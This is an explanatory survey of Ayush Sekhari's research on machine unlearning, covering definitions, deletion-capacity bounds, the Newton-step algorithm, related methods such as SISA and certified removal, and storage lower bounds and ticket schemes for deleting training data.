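# Ayush Sekhari's work on machine unlearning: algorithms, guarantees and limits

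## What machine unlearning is and where Sekhari's work begins

Machine unlearning means updating a trained model so that it behaves as if its training data had never included certain examples. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015, and much of the interest since then has come from privacy law. Ayush Sekhari, a computer scientist who works mainly on the theory of machine learning, published his first paper on the subject in 2021. He and several groups of coauthors have since proved bounds on how many examples a system can delete and how much it must store to delete them. They have also run experiments on neural networks, where proofs are mostly missing.

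If a patient withdraws after a research group has trained a model to diagnose a disease from patients' records, the group can quickly delete that patient's record from its database. But deleting the record doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusted to fit all the records, including that one. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reprints an email in which the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people, told researchers that some participants no longer wanted anyone to use their data. By then researchers had trained thousands of models on the collection.

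The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure, but it leaves some doubt about whether a company that deletes a record must also do something about the models it trained on that record. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further in a settlement with Everalbum, a photo app developer, announced in January 2021. Everalbum had allegedly promised to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts, then kept them. The settlement, which the FTC later made final, requires the company to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it built with users' uploads. In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) take the order as a sign that organisations must retrain their models when users leave. That seems a generous reading, since the order settled allegations of deception against one company and required it to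 delete the models, not retrain them. Whatever the law requires, keeping such models can put people's privacy at risk, since researchers had already shown that an outsider can extract people's data from a trained model.

### Retraining and the ways around it

S denotes the full training set, U the forget set (the examples to delete) and S \ U the examples that remain. Retraining from scratch means discarding the model and training a new one on S \ U. The new model is not influenced by U, so researchers judge other methods by how close they come to it. Sekhari and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training a modern model takes weeks of computing and resources worth millions, and a company with many users would have to repeat the training after each deletion request. Retraining also requires the company to keep all of S for as long as the model is in service, which can conflict with rules on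 how long it may hold raw personal data. The company could instead prepare backup models in advance, each leaving out certain examples, but the number of backups then grows with the size of the training set.

For some models there is a shortcut to exactly the result that retraining would have given. Researchers call this exact unlearning. Cao and Yang's method, as *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes it, puts a layer of sums between the training data and the learning algorithm. To delete an example, one updates the sums. The simplest case is a "model" that is just an average. Suppose the data are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with an average of 6, and the person who contributed the 10 withdraws. The formula for removing m examples from an average $\hat{w}$ of n examples is

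$$\tilde{w} = \frac{n}{n-m}\Big(\hat{w} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z \in U} z\Big),$$

which here gives (5/4) × (6 − 2) = 5, the average of the four numbers that remain. Nobody had to look at those four numbers again. Linear regression allows a similar update. Neural networks do not, because training one takes a long series of small adjustments, each of which starts from the result of the one before. A record that nudged an early adjustment has indirectly altered all the later ones, and there is no sum from which to subtract it.

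Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, dealt with this by limiting how many models each record can influence. Their method, SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, Aggregated), splits the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each independently. To answer a query, the system runs all the models and combines their outputs, for example by averaging. With five equal shards, deleting one example affects only one model. Retraining that model takes about a fifth as long as retraining all five, if training time grows linearly with the amount of data, as Bourtoule and colleagues assume. Slicing reduces retraining time further. Each model takes in its shard one slice at a time, and the system saves the parameters before adding each new slice. If the deleted example was in the eighth slice of ten, retraining can start from the parameters saved after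 the seventh.

The saving shrinks quickly when requests arrive together and fall on several shards, as *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out. If ten requests fall at random across five shards, they miss an average of 5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.5, shards, so the system must usually retrain four or all five models. Accuracy can also suffer, since each model learns from only a fifth of the data. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning*, this does no harm on simple tasks, but on complex ones SISA must be combined with techniques such as transfer learning, in which a model starts from parameters learned on other data.

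Whether SISA counts as exact unlearning is also unsettled. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) classifies it as exact. Sekhari and colleagues call its guarantee weaker because it requires only that retraining could have produced the resulting model, however unlikely that was. The likelihood matters because training is random, so retraining on the same data can produce different models.

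### From identical to nearly indistinguishable

Many training procedures start from random parameters and go through the data in random order, so two training runs on the same data give two different models. "The model that retraining would have given" then picks out no single model, and Ginart and colleagues replaced it with a statement about probabilities. Their deletion operation has to output each possible model with exactly the probability that retraining would have given it:

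$$A(D_{-i}) =_d R_A(D, A(D), i).$$

Here A is the learning algorithm, D the dataset, $D_{-i}$ the dataset without example i, and $R_A$ the deletion operation. The symbol $=_d$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution.

They met this standard for k-means clustering, a method that sorts points into k groups around k centres. One of their two algorithms rounds the centres to a grid at every step. Each centre is an average of many points, so removing one usually moves it too little to change its rounded position. The algorithm checks for a change and retrains from scratch if it finds one. Across six datasets, the two algorithms handled deletions on average more than 100 times faster than the usual method and produced clusters of comparable quality.

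Sekhari and colleagues credit the 2019 paper with the looser idea that the two distributions need only be close. That idea appears there only as a brief remark with an appendix, and the paper's main definition requires the distributions to be exactly equal.

The measure of closeness comes from differential privacy, which guarantees that the output distribution of a computation hardly changes when any one person's data is added or removed. Two small numbers, ε and δ, limit the change. If any outcome has probability p when the data include a certain person, its probability without that person may be at most $e^{\varepsilon} p + \delta$, and the same bound must hold in the other direction. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, an outcome with a probability of 20% can rise to 22.1% at most, so an observer who sees it learns almost nothing about whether the person took part. With ε = 1, the probability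 could rise to about 54%, so the guarantee is much weaker.

A differentially private model depends so little on any one person that a few people's data can be deleted without updating the model, though this usually makes it less accurate. Deletion differs from differential privacy because it does not require protecting the people whose data remain. Ginart and colleagues point out that even an algorithm that published its entire dataset could support deletion by publishing the dataset again without the deleted record.

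### Sekhari and the 2021 definition

Sekhari wrote the 2021 paper at Cornell University, where he took his PhD under Karthik Sridharan and Robert Kleinberg. Before Cornell, he earned an undergraduate degree from IIT Kanpur in India and spent a year in Google's Brain residency programme, according to the biography for his seminar talk *ML for an Interactive World*. After his PhD, he became a postdoctoral researcher at MIT. According to his homepage, he finished there in July 2025 and joined the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, to work on AI for protein engineering. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) lists his affiliation as Boston University. Most of his research is in learning theory and reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error. ML Anthology's page *Sekhari, Ayush* has 41 entries, of which ten concern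 unlearning, or seven papers without repeats and workshop versions. He has published positions on unlearning but not on AI risk or governance at large.

The 2021 paper, which he wrote with Jayadev Acharya, Gautam Kamath and Ananda Theertha Suresh, works with a pair of algorithms. The learning algorithm A turns S into a model A(S) and also stores some statistics T(S), such as an average. The unlearning algorithm Ā later takes the forget set U, the model A(S) and the statistics T(S), but not S itself, and outputs a new model. The pair satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning for up to m deletions if, for every training set S, every forget set U of at most m examples and every set W of possible models,

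$$\Pr[\bar{A}(U, A(S), T(S)) \in W] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\bar{A}(\varnothing, A(S \setminus U), T(S \setminus U)) \in W] + \delta,$$

and if the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged.

The left side describes a company that trained on the full dataset and then deleted U. The right side describes a company that never had U, trained on the rest, and ran the unlearning algorithm on an empty request (∅). An observer who sees the final model can barely tell which company released it.

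The definition includes the empty request so that A(S), the model the company uses before any deletion request, needs no noise. Suppose the learning algorithm involves no randomness, training without U would give a one-number model of 0.500, and the unlearning algorithm's quick update gives 0.501. If the definition compared this update with A(S \ U) directly, an observer who saw 0.501 would know that a deletion had taken place, however small the gap. Hiding the deletion would require a random learning algorithm, and, as Sekhari and colleagues object, every model would then lose some accuracy even if nobody ever asked for a deletion. Under the 2021 definition, the unlearning algorithm can add the noise instead, both when it deletes U and when it handles the empty request after training without U. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the two outputs follow bell curves whose centres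 are 0.001 apart. At any value within two standard deviations of either centre, the higher curve is less than 25% above the lower.

The unlearned model therefore has to resemble a model that was retrained on S \ U and then processed by the unlearning algorithm, including any noise the algorithm adds, but it need not resemble the retrained model before this step.

### What the definition leaves uncovered

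An observer who kept the model from before the deletion can defeat even exact unlearning. In the example of the five numbers, the company first publishes an average of 6 for five people and then an average of 5 for four. Anyone who noted both can compute 5 × 6 − 4 × 5 = 10, which is the deleted value. The 2021 definition constrains only the model produced after the deletion, so it does not protect against this comparison. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the same idea to attack trained classifiers. Their attack uses the outputs of the old and new models to infer whether a given record was in the original training data. They aimed it mainly at retraining from scratch, which is considered the gold standard. It worked less well on SISA with five shards, probably because averaging five models dilutes the influence of any one record.

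Lu and colleagues note that the definition also doesn't cover the statistics T(S), the auxiliary information a system stores alongside the model. If the old average is still on disk after the deletion, someone who breaks in can do the same subtraction. Lu and colleagues also find the definition too strict, because it guards against an attacker who knows every remaining example, even those the system never kept. They call such an attacker unrealistic, and dropping the assumption that the attacker knows all this changes how much a system has to store.

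The 2021 paper also assumes that all the deletion requests arrive in one batch. In practice they arrive over time, and people may decide to leave because of something the current model did. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) argues that existing deletion methods are inadequate when later requests depend on earlier models, and even when they do not. Its remedy again involves privacy, because a system must protect the records of those who stayed in order to protect the people who left.

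Retraining is a less obvious standard for today's models than it was for those of 2021. Yu (2026), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, observes that researchers defined the goal for models trained on uniform batches of data, while developers now often train a model in several stages. Lu and colleagues point out that the standard also assumes the remaining data carry little information about the deleted data. If S holds ten near-copies of a document and U contains one of them, a model retrained on the other nine can still reproduce the content. This hardly matters when deleting one patient's record, but it matters a good deal to someone trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

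The two inequalities also do not require the resulting model to perform well. An unlearning algorithm that ignores its input and always returns the same parameters satisfies them with ε = δ = 0, but is useless. Sekhari and colleagues therefore add a requirement on test loss, the model's average error on new data from the same source as the training data. They define a system's deletion capacity as the largest number of examples it can unlearn while keeping test loss within 0.01 of the best possible.

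## Proofs about how many examples can be deleted

Before 2021, theorists mostly judged an unlearning algorithm by its training loss, the average error on the examples left after deletion. Sekhari and colleagues objected that a model is only useful if it works on new data, and they used coin flips to show how much the two standards can differ. For example, 1,000 flips of a fair coin might give 500 ones and 500 zeros. The model is a single number w, and its loss on a flip z is the squared error (w − z)². The best w for these flips is their average, 0.5, which is also the best w for future flips.

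Now suppose that everyone who asks for deletion contributed a one. The update formula for averages removes each flip exactly, without noise, and would keep working until only one flip was left. But each deletion lowers the average, which is (500 − m)/(1000 − m) after m deletions. The test loss exceeds the best possible value by the square of the distance between that average and 0.5. This excess is 0.0099 after 166 deletions. The 167th deletion lowers the average to 0.3998 and raises the excess above 0.01.

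In symbols, the deletion capacity for a model with d parameters and n training examples is

$$m(d,n) = \max\Big\{ m : \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{U \subseteq S,\ |U| \le m} F\big(\bar{A}(U, A(S), T(S))\big) - F^{*}\Big] \le 0.01 \Big\},$$

where F is the test loss and F* is its lowest possible value. The limit of 0.01 is arbitrary, and any small constant would do. The maximum inside the brackets makes the definition strict, because it amounts to letting an adversary look at the training set and choose the worst possible forget set. If people left at random instead, 975 of the 1,000 flips could go before the expected excess passed 0.01. Real deletion requests probably fall somewhere between these extremes.

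Sekhari and colleagues also proved that, for some losses and data, no algorithm can delete more than cn examples, where c is a constant below 1, even if it can reread all the remaining data. The coin example shows roughly why. If 286 ones are deleted, the remaining 714 flips look like flips of a coin that lands on one only 30% of the time. An unlearning algorithm receives the forget set, so it could in principle correct for the fact that all the deleted flips were ones. But then its output would differ from that of a company that never had those flips. If the outputs must match exactly, the same estimate has to be within 0.1 of both 0.5 and 0.3. Only 0.4 is, so no more ones could be deleted.

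### The gap between unlearning and differential privacy

The easiest way to unlearn is to train with differential privacy and then ignore deletion requests. Sekhari and colleagues showed that this approach can delete about n/√d examples. Their own algorithm, which makes use of the forget set, can delete at least

$$c \cdot \frac{n\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{(d \log(1/\delta))^{1/4}}$$

examples, where c depends on the loss function. With a million training examples and 10,000 parameters, that is roughly 100,000 deletions against 10,000 for the privacy-based approach, ignoring constants and logarithms.

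To call this a strict separation, they also had to show that no method that ignores the forget set could do as well. They used an earlier result that, on some problems, such a method can't delete even one example unless n exceeds about √d/ε. This result covers only the deletion of a single example, and other researchers didn't cover the remaining cases until 2023.

### One Newton step and some noise

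The algorithm behind the larger number relies on the Hessian, a d × d table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the trained model. Training finds the parameters ŵ that minimise the average loss $\hat{F}$ on S, and the system stores the Hessian at that point. It can then discard the training data. When a forget set of m examples arrives, the algorithm first subtracts the forget set's share of the curvature:

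$$\hat{H} = \frac{1}{n-m}\Big(n\nabla^2 \hat{F}(\hat{w}) - \sum_{z \in U} \nabla^2 f(\hat{w}, z)\Big).$$

It then takes one step towards the parameters that retraining would have found:

$$\bar{w} = \hat{w} + \frac{1}{n-m}\,\hat{H}^{-1} \sum_{z \in U} \nabla f(\hat{w}, z).$$

f is the loss on one example, and ∇f is its gradient, the slope of that loss in each parameter. At ŵ the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, so the sum over the remaining examples is minus the sum over the forget set. The algorithm can therefore calculate the slope on the remaining examples even though it no longer has them. Newton's method, a standard optimisation technique, combines this slope with the curvature to approximate the loss as a quadratic, bowl-shaped function, then moves to that function's minimum.

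For the coin flips, the loss is exactly quadratic, with a second derivative of 2 everywhere, so Ĥ = 2. If we delete 100 ones, their gradients sum to 100 × 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −100, and the step is −100/(900 × 2) ≈ −0.0556. This moves the average from 0.5 to 400/900 ≈ 0.444, which is the exact average of the remaining flips.

For most losses the curvature changes from place to place, so the step misses slightly. Deleting m examples moves the best parameters by at most 2mL/(λn), where L limits how steep the loss on any example can be and λ is the least curvature it can have. The error of a Newton step grows with the square of the distance it has to cover. If M limits how fast the curvature can change, the distance between w̄ and the retrained model ŵ′ satisfies

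$$\|\hat{w}' - \bar{w}\| \le \frac{2ML^2m^2}{\lambda^3 n^2}.$$

For the coin flips M is zero, and so is the error.

Even a tiny error can reveal a deletion, so the algorithm ends by adding Gaussian noise to every parameter, with a standard deviation equal to the error bound times √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε.

The square in the error bound explains the gap between the two approaches. A method that ignores the forget set must add enough noise to hide the whole difference between the old model and the retrained one, which is of order m/n. After the Newton step, the noise only has to hide an error of order m²/n². If m is 1,000 and n is a million, these are of order one thousandth and one millionth. Noise in d parameters has a total length of about √d times its standard deviation, and the test loss rises in proportion. Keeping √d × m/n below a fixed limit lets m grow only like n/√d, while keeping √d × m²/n²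 below that limit lets it grow like n/d^(1/4).

### What the algorithm needs

The proof requires a strongly convex loss, meaning that λ is above zero and the loss has a single lowest point. The loss and its Hessian must also be Lipschitz, meaning that L and M, respectively, are finite. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, Sekhari and colleagues add a penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to make it so. Logistic regression, a common classification method, fits this framework. Neural networks generally do not, and the 2021 paper leaves non-convex losses as an open problem. The proof also needs training to come within about 1/n² of the exact minimum.

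Even when all the conditions hold, the λ³ in the error bound can make the bound too large to be useful. If L and M are 1, λ is 0.01, and 1,000 of a million examples are deleted, the bound on the whole move is 0.2, while the bound on the error after the Newton step is 2. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the step helps. But these are worst-case figures, and the real error may be much smaller. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, computed similar bounds for a classifier of handwritten digits. Their worst-case bound was several orders of magnitude larger than one calculated from the actual data, which was itself well above the true error.

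Storage is a harder limit. The Hessian has d² entries, regardless of the number of training examples. At 4 bytes per entry, it takes up 400 megabytes for a model with 10,000 parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, it takes up about 4 exabytes, a billion times the size of the model.

The algorithm must also invert a d × d matrix, which takes about $d^{\omega}$ operations, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. In 2021 mathematicians knew only that ω was between 2 and about 2.38. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the company says it has formalised the result in the proof checker Lean. For 10,000 parameters, an exponent of 9/4 lowers the count from about 3.3 billion operations to 1 billion, again ignoring constants. However, the exponent describes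 how the count grows for very large matrices, and Maier expects no change in practical computing.

### Certified removal

Guo and colleagues had already used the Newton step before 2021 for what they call certified removal, which also requires the updated model to be nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one. They add the noise earlier, by including a random term in the training loss. This term hides the small errors that later deletions leave behind, but only up to a fixed limit on their total. The system keeps a running sum of its error bounds and retrains from scratch when the sum exceeds that limit.

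Guo and colleagues tested the method on a million photographs of ten kinds of scene, using a linear classifier on top of a network that others had trained on public images. An ordinary classifier reached an accuracy of 88.6%, and a version that could handle more than 10,000 deletions before retraining reached 83.3%. Each deletion took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. They call the loss of 5.3 percentage points small, but it is present even before anything is deleted. The 2021 definition was meant to avoid this kind of loss.

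| | Data needed to delete | Noise | Losses covered | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | The full training set | In the training loss | Convex losses for linear models | Near-indistinguishability and a small gradient on the remaining data |
| Sekhari and colleagues | The forget set and a d × d matrix | Added by the unlearning algorithm | Convex losses with a Lipschitz Hessian | Near-indistinguishability and low test loss |
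| SISA | The remaining data in the affected shards, plus saved models | None | Any | The deleted data play no part in the new model, with no bound on its error |

The 2021 paper has no experiments, so there is no accuracy figure to set beside the 83.3%.

### Tighter limits for privacy-based unlearning

Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, settled how much a system can delete if it stores nothing except the model. If α is the permitted excess in test loss, the answer for convex losses is of order

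$$\frac{n\varepsilon\alpha}{\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}}.$$

For strongly convex losses, √α replaces α. They proved that an algorithm can achieve these numbers of deletions and that no algorithm can do better in general. This result fills the gap left by the 2021 single-deletion argument.

Their formula also shows how much ignoring constants can overstate the capacity. With a million examples, 10,000 parameters, ε = 1 and α = 0.01, the privacy-based capacity is about 1,000 for strongly convex losses and 100 for convex ones, rather than 10,000, even before the logarithm reduces it further. The Newton step also loses a factor of ten in the strongly convex case, so its advantage there stays about the same.

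Huang and Canonne nevertheless see a reason to prefer the weaker approach, since an intruder can steal anything a system stores about its training data. They also show that when deletion requests arrive one after another, k rounds of deletion weaken the guarantee from ε to at most kε, provided the algorithm stores no extra information and leaves the model unchanged when nobody asks for a deletion.

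### Does the number of parameters have to matter?

Sekhari and colleagues did not know whether n/d^(1/4) was the best possible capacity. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, achieved a capacity of order n√α, which does not depend on d. In the example above, that is about 100,000 deletions, compared with 10,000 for the Newton step. Their algorithm starts from the old model, runs gradient descent (many small steps downhill) on the remaining data until it is very near the minimum, and then adds noise. Known limits on estimating an average from tampered data imply that no algorithm can improve on n√α in general.

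Allouah and colleagues say that this answers the 2021 question, but the conditions only partly match. Both results concern strongly convex, Lipschitz losses. The newer one measures closeness differently, using the Rényi divergence, and replaces the condition on how fast the curvature changes with a limit on the curvature itself. A much more important difference than these fairly technical ones is that gradient descent has to read the remaining examples, whereas the 2021 algorithm works without them. Allouah and colleagues do not include those examples in the d numbers they count as storage.

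A high capacity is also less surprising when a system may keep all its data, because retraining from scratch has a high capacity too. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also count running time. The amount of computation saved depends on how little data is deleted. In the same example, with every constant in their bounds set to 1, retraining takes about 4.6 units of computation, as does unlearning 1% of the data, while unlearning 0.1% takes about 0.7. The 2021 question remains open for systems whose storage may not grow with the training set.

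Their analysis also shows that unlearning can take longer than retraining when the forget set contains data unlike the rest, because a single such example can move the original model arbitrarily far from the retrained one. To prevent this, they discard the most extreme gradient values at every step of the original training, so that outliers never move the model far.

### Cheaper updates

In *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022) sped up the Newton step for deletion requests that arrive one at a time. The 2021 algorithm would have to invert a new matrix for each request, whereas they invert the Hessian once and reuse it. This reduces the time for m separate deletions from order md³ to md², and the deletion capacity stays of the same order.

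In the same paper, Suriyakumar and Wilson proved that all the approximate unlearning algorithms published by then can fail if the model was chosen from several versions for doing best on held-out data. Developers often choose models this way, for example after training with different values of λ. The deleted examples may have influenced which version was chosen, and a small correction to that version doesn't revisit the choice.

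In *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoid building the Hessian. After training, they use the record of training steps to compute a vector for each example that estimates how the final model would differ without it. To delete an example, they add its vector to the parameters, then add noise. With n training examples and d parameters, the vectors require storing nd numbers instead of d². This is less when d is larger than n, but it grows with the dataset, which the 2021 paper's method was designed to avoid.

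They tested this on a small neural network with 21,840 parameters, deleting a fifth of the training examples one by one. The additions took 0.03 seconds in total and left an accuracy of 91.5%, compared with 93.75% for retraining. The 2021 algorithm took more than an hour and a half, about eight times as long as retraining, and ended at 83.5%, but it assumes a convex loss, which this network doesn't have. The formal guarantee in this test was nearly meaningless for both methods, because Qiao and colleagues set ε to 100, which allows an outcome to be $e^{100}$ times as likely with the deleted data as without them. For logistic regression they used ε = 1, and the accuracy gap was smaller, with 87.5% for their method and 86.25% for the Newton step.

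Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, again use the Hessian but take several Newton steps instead of one. A single step is reliable only when the old and new models are close together, but their method works from any distance for linear models with losses such as the logistic loss. They proved that unlearning is easy if the original model already predicts the deleted data well or if those data are a small share of the total. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the precision required, so a stricter guarantee adds only a few steps, though each one takes another pass over the remaining data. They also add less noise in directions where the remaining examples vary a lot. They measure success by the distance to the retrained model, so they give no new figure for deletion capacity.

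## Proofs about how much must be stored in order to delete

The 2021 algorithm keeps a Hessian instead of its training data, but it only approximates retraining, and only for convex losses. Sekhari's later theoretical papers mostly concern rules that output 0 or 1, where there is no gradient to follow. Their question is how many bits a learner must store to be able to delete any set of examples later without having kept the data.

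*Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (Ghazi, Kamath, Sekhari and colleagues, 2023) starts from a "central model" of unlearning. The learner sees the training set S, outputs a rule that makes as few mistakes on S as possible, and stores some extra bits. Later it receives the forget set U and must output exactly the rule it would have learned from S \ U. It could store all of S, but then its storage would grow in proportion to n, the number of training examples. Ghazi and colleagues call a scheme space-efficient if its storage grows only polynomially with the logarithms of n, of the number of possible examples and of the number of rules in the class.

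Threshold rules meet this standard. Such a rule labels a number 1 if it exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. If some threshold fits all the examples, the learner can find one by binary search and store a count of mistakes for each threshold it tried. Suppose the possible values run from 1 to 14, the only 0-labelled example above 7 is a 9, and the 1-labelled examples start at 12. The learner tries 7, which mislabels the 9, and then 11, which labels every example correctly. If the person who contributed the 9 withdraws, the count for 7 drops from one to zero, so the learner returns to 7, the threshold it would have chosen without the 9. With a thousand possible values and a million examples, the learner needs about ten counts of 20 bits each.

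### Where central storage fails

A slightly different class requires much more storage. A point function labels a single value 1 and every other value 0. Suppose the possible values are 1 to 1,001, nobody contributed a 1,001, and every other value appears once or twice, always with the label 0. The only point function that makes no mistakes is the one that labels 1,001 as 1. Then somebody who contributed a 37 withdraws. If a second 37 remains, the function must stay the same. If none remains, a learner that breaks ties by taking the smallest value would choose 37 when retrained. The learner therefore needs 1,000 bits to store whether each of the 1,000 values appeared once or twice. This requirement disappears if the learner may also output a rule that labels everything 0, or if no example appears twice.

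Thresholds are also hard to unlearn with little storage when no threshold fits all the labels. Ghazi and colleagues built a dataset from groups of four neighbouring values, each labelled either 1, 0, 1, 0 or 1, 1, 0, 0. Deleting the outer two values of a group leaves the inner two labelled 0, 1 or 1, 0, and the best threshold lies between them only if the labels are 0, 1. The right answer depends on the group's original pattern, so the learner must store at least one bit per group, or n/4 bits in all.

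A class of rules with a small VC dimension can still require a lot of storage for deletion. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold gives the smaller of two values a 1 and the larger a 0. A learner needs only a few examples to learn a class with a small VC dimension. But in *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms* (2025), Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues, including Sekhari, constructed classes of constant VC dimension for which central storage must grow in proportion to n, so the learner can do little better than store everything.

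### Tickets

Ghazi and colleagues avoid some of these limits by spreading the storage across contributors. The learner gives each contributor a small ticket to return with their example when they request deletion. The learner itself stores little more than the current rule.

Take eight labelled points in this order: (3,0), (5,0), (9,1), (6,0), (7,0), (12,1), (2,0), (14,1). The learner sets the threshold at the largest 0-labelled value, which is 7. It also arranges the points as the leaves of a binary tree, so that they form pairs, the pairs form groups of four, and the two groups of four form the whole. It summarises each group by its largest 0-labelled value, or by 0 if there is none. The ticket for the fifth point, (7,0), holds its position and the summaries of the groups that branch off on the way from that point to the top of the tree:

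| Positions | Examples | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | (12,1) | 0 |
| 7–8 | (2,0), (14,1) | 2 |
| 1–4 | (3,0), (5,0), (9,1), (6,0) | 6 |

Together these groups contain every point except the fifth. When the fifth point's contributor asks for deletion, the learner takes the largest of 0, 2 and 6 and moves the threshold from 7 to 6, as retraining would.

If the fourth contributor, with (6,0), leaves at the same time, the learner uses only the summaries that cover no deleted point. The fourth ticket supplies 5 for the first two points and 0 for the third, and the fifth ticket supplies 0 and 2. The new threshold is 5, which is again correct.

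The method works for any class that is mergeable, meaning that the learner can compute the summary of two groups combined from their separate summaries. If a summary takes C bits, a ticket takes O(C log n) bits. With about a million examples and values up to 1,000, a ticket holds 20 summaries of 10 bits each and a 20-bit position, for a total of 220 bits. For thresholds, a simpler ticket of about 42 bits is enough. The learner sorts the 0-labelled examples from largest to smallest and writes on each ticket the example itself, the next one down and the position in the order. When the 7 is deleted, its ticket supplies the 6 that should replace it.

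The scheme has drawbacks that the bit counts leave out. Total storage still grows with n, although no single party holds much of it. Contributors have to keep their tickets for as long as they might want their data deleted, and the scheme can't delete the data of anyone who has lost their ticket. Tickets also contain information about other people's data, which is presumably why Ghazi and colleagues mention encrypting them.

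The guarantee covers only one round of deletions. Suppose the fifth contributor asks for deletion first and the fourth asks a week later. The fourth ticket still holds the summary 7 for positions 5 to 8, so the learner would move the threshold back up to the value it had deleted. It could avoid this by keeping the fifth contributor's ticket and example, but then it would be storing the data it was supposed to delete. The binary-search scheme for consistent thresholds avoids this problem because it can keep subtracting mistakes from its counts.

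### Counting to zero

Point functions have no short mergeable summary, so they need a different kind of ticket. Ghazi and colleagues reduced the problem of designing one to a puzzle they call count-to-zero. Each member of a group of unknown size m receives a ticket, some members return theirs, and the learner must tell whether anyone is left. The obvious solution is to write m on every ticket, which takes about 20 bits for a million people.

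Much shorter tickets will do. Suppose the group has between four and eight members and each ticket carries a single symbol, a or b:

| Members | Tickets marked a | Tickets marked b |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 |

One bit per ticket is enough here because no row contains another. A larger group always has fewer tickets marked a. If four people hand in two a's and two b's, somebody must remain, because that is not the full set for a group of four.

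For groups of any size, Ghazi and colleagues built families of tickets with the same property, using an alphabet whose size grows extremely slowly with the size of the group. The ticket size is O(log α⁻¹(m)), where α⁻¹ is the inverse of the fast-growing Ackermann function. In their version, the first four values of α are 2, 4, 16 and a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. So α⁻¹(m) is 4 for a million people and for any larger group that could occur in practice.

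With one such puzzle for each value, the learner can check whether a second 37 remains. This reduces central storage for point functions from the number of possible values to roughly the logarithm of that number.

Ghazi and colleagues proved that, for any class with at least two rules, ticket size and central storage cannot both stay constant as n grows. If both were constant, central storage would have finitely many possible contents, so infinitely many group sizes would share the same contents. There would also be a fixed number of ticket symbols, so among those groups, the full set of tickets for some smaller group would be contained in the set for a larger one. When those tickets came in, the learner would have the same information whether the whole smaller group had left or only part of the larger one. Ghazi and colleagues leave open how fast the storage must grow.

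### Eluder dimension and star number

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues looked for general measures that would predict how much storage a class of rules needs. They mainly studied a simpler task, realizability testing, in which the learner must decide whether some rule in the class fits all the remaining examples. Deletions make this tricky because removing one bad example can change the answer from no to yes.

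Their lower bound for central storage uses the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of labelled points in which rules consistent with all the earlier points still disagree about each new point. For thresholds on the values 1 to 1,000, the sequence (1,0), (2,0), ..., (1000,0) has this property, so the eluder dimension is 1,000. Central storage must be at least of the order of the smaller of n and the eluder dimension.

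Thresholds illustrate why. Suppose every value from 1 to 1,000 has a 1-labelled example, and some values also have a 0-labelled one. Anyone with the learner's stored bits could use deletion requests to find out which values have both. They would first ask to delete all 1-labelled examples below 1,000. A threshold then fits the remaining data only if there is no 0-labelled 1,000. Starting again from the same stored bits, they would ask to delete all 1-labelled examples below 999, plus the 0-labelled 1,000 if they had found one, and continue in this way down to 1. The stored bits must therefore contain 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts.

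The upper bound for tickets uses the star number, the size of the largest set of labelled points that some rule fits and that some rule can still fit after any one label is flipped. For thresholds it is 2. With (5,0) and (6,1), thresholds of 4 and 6 each flip one label, but no third point can be added. If the star number is s, tickets of size O(s log|Z| log n) are enough, where |Z| is the number of possible examples, and the central storage is a single bit. A few examples determine which rules are still possible (for thresholds, the largest point labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1), and these examples can serve as summaries in the tree.

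| Measure | Thresholds on 1 to 1,000 | Storage for realizability testing |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 1 | Central storage is at least of this order |
| Star number | 2 | Tickets need at most this order, times logarithms |
| Eluder dimension | 1,000 | Central storage is at least of this order, or of order n if that is smaller |

The star number is never larger than the eluder dimension and, as the table shows, can be far smaller, so tickets help a great deal for some classes. But Cherapanamjeri and colleagues constructed a class with VC dimension at most 3 for which even the size of the tickets must grow like √n. The star number can also overstate the ticket size needed, since some classes with a large star number need only tiny tickets. Whether central storage polynomial in the eluder dimension is always enough remains an open problem.

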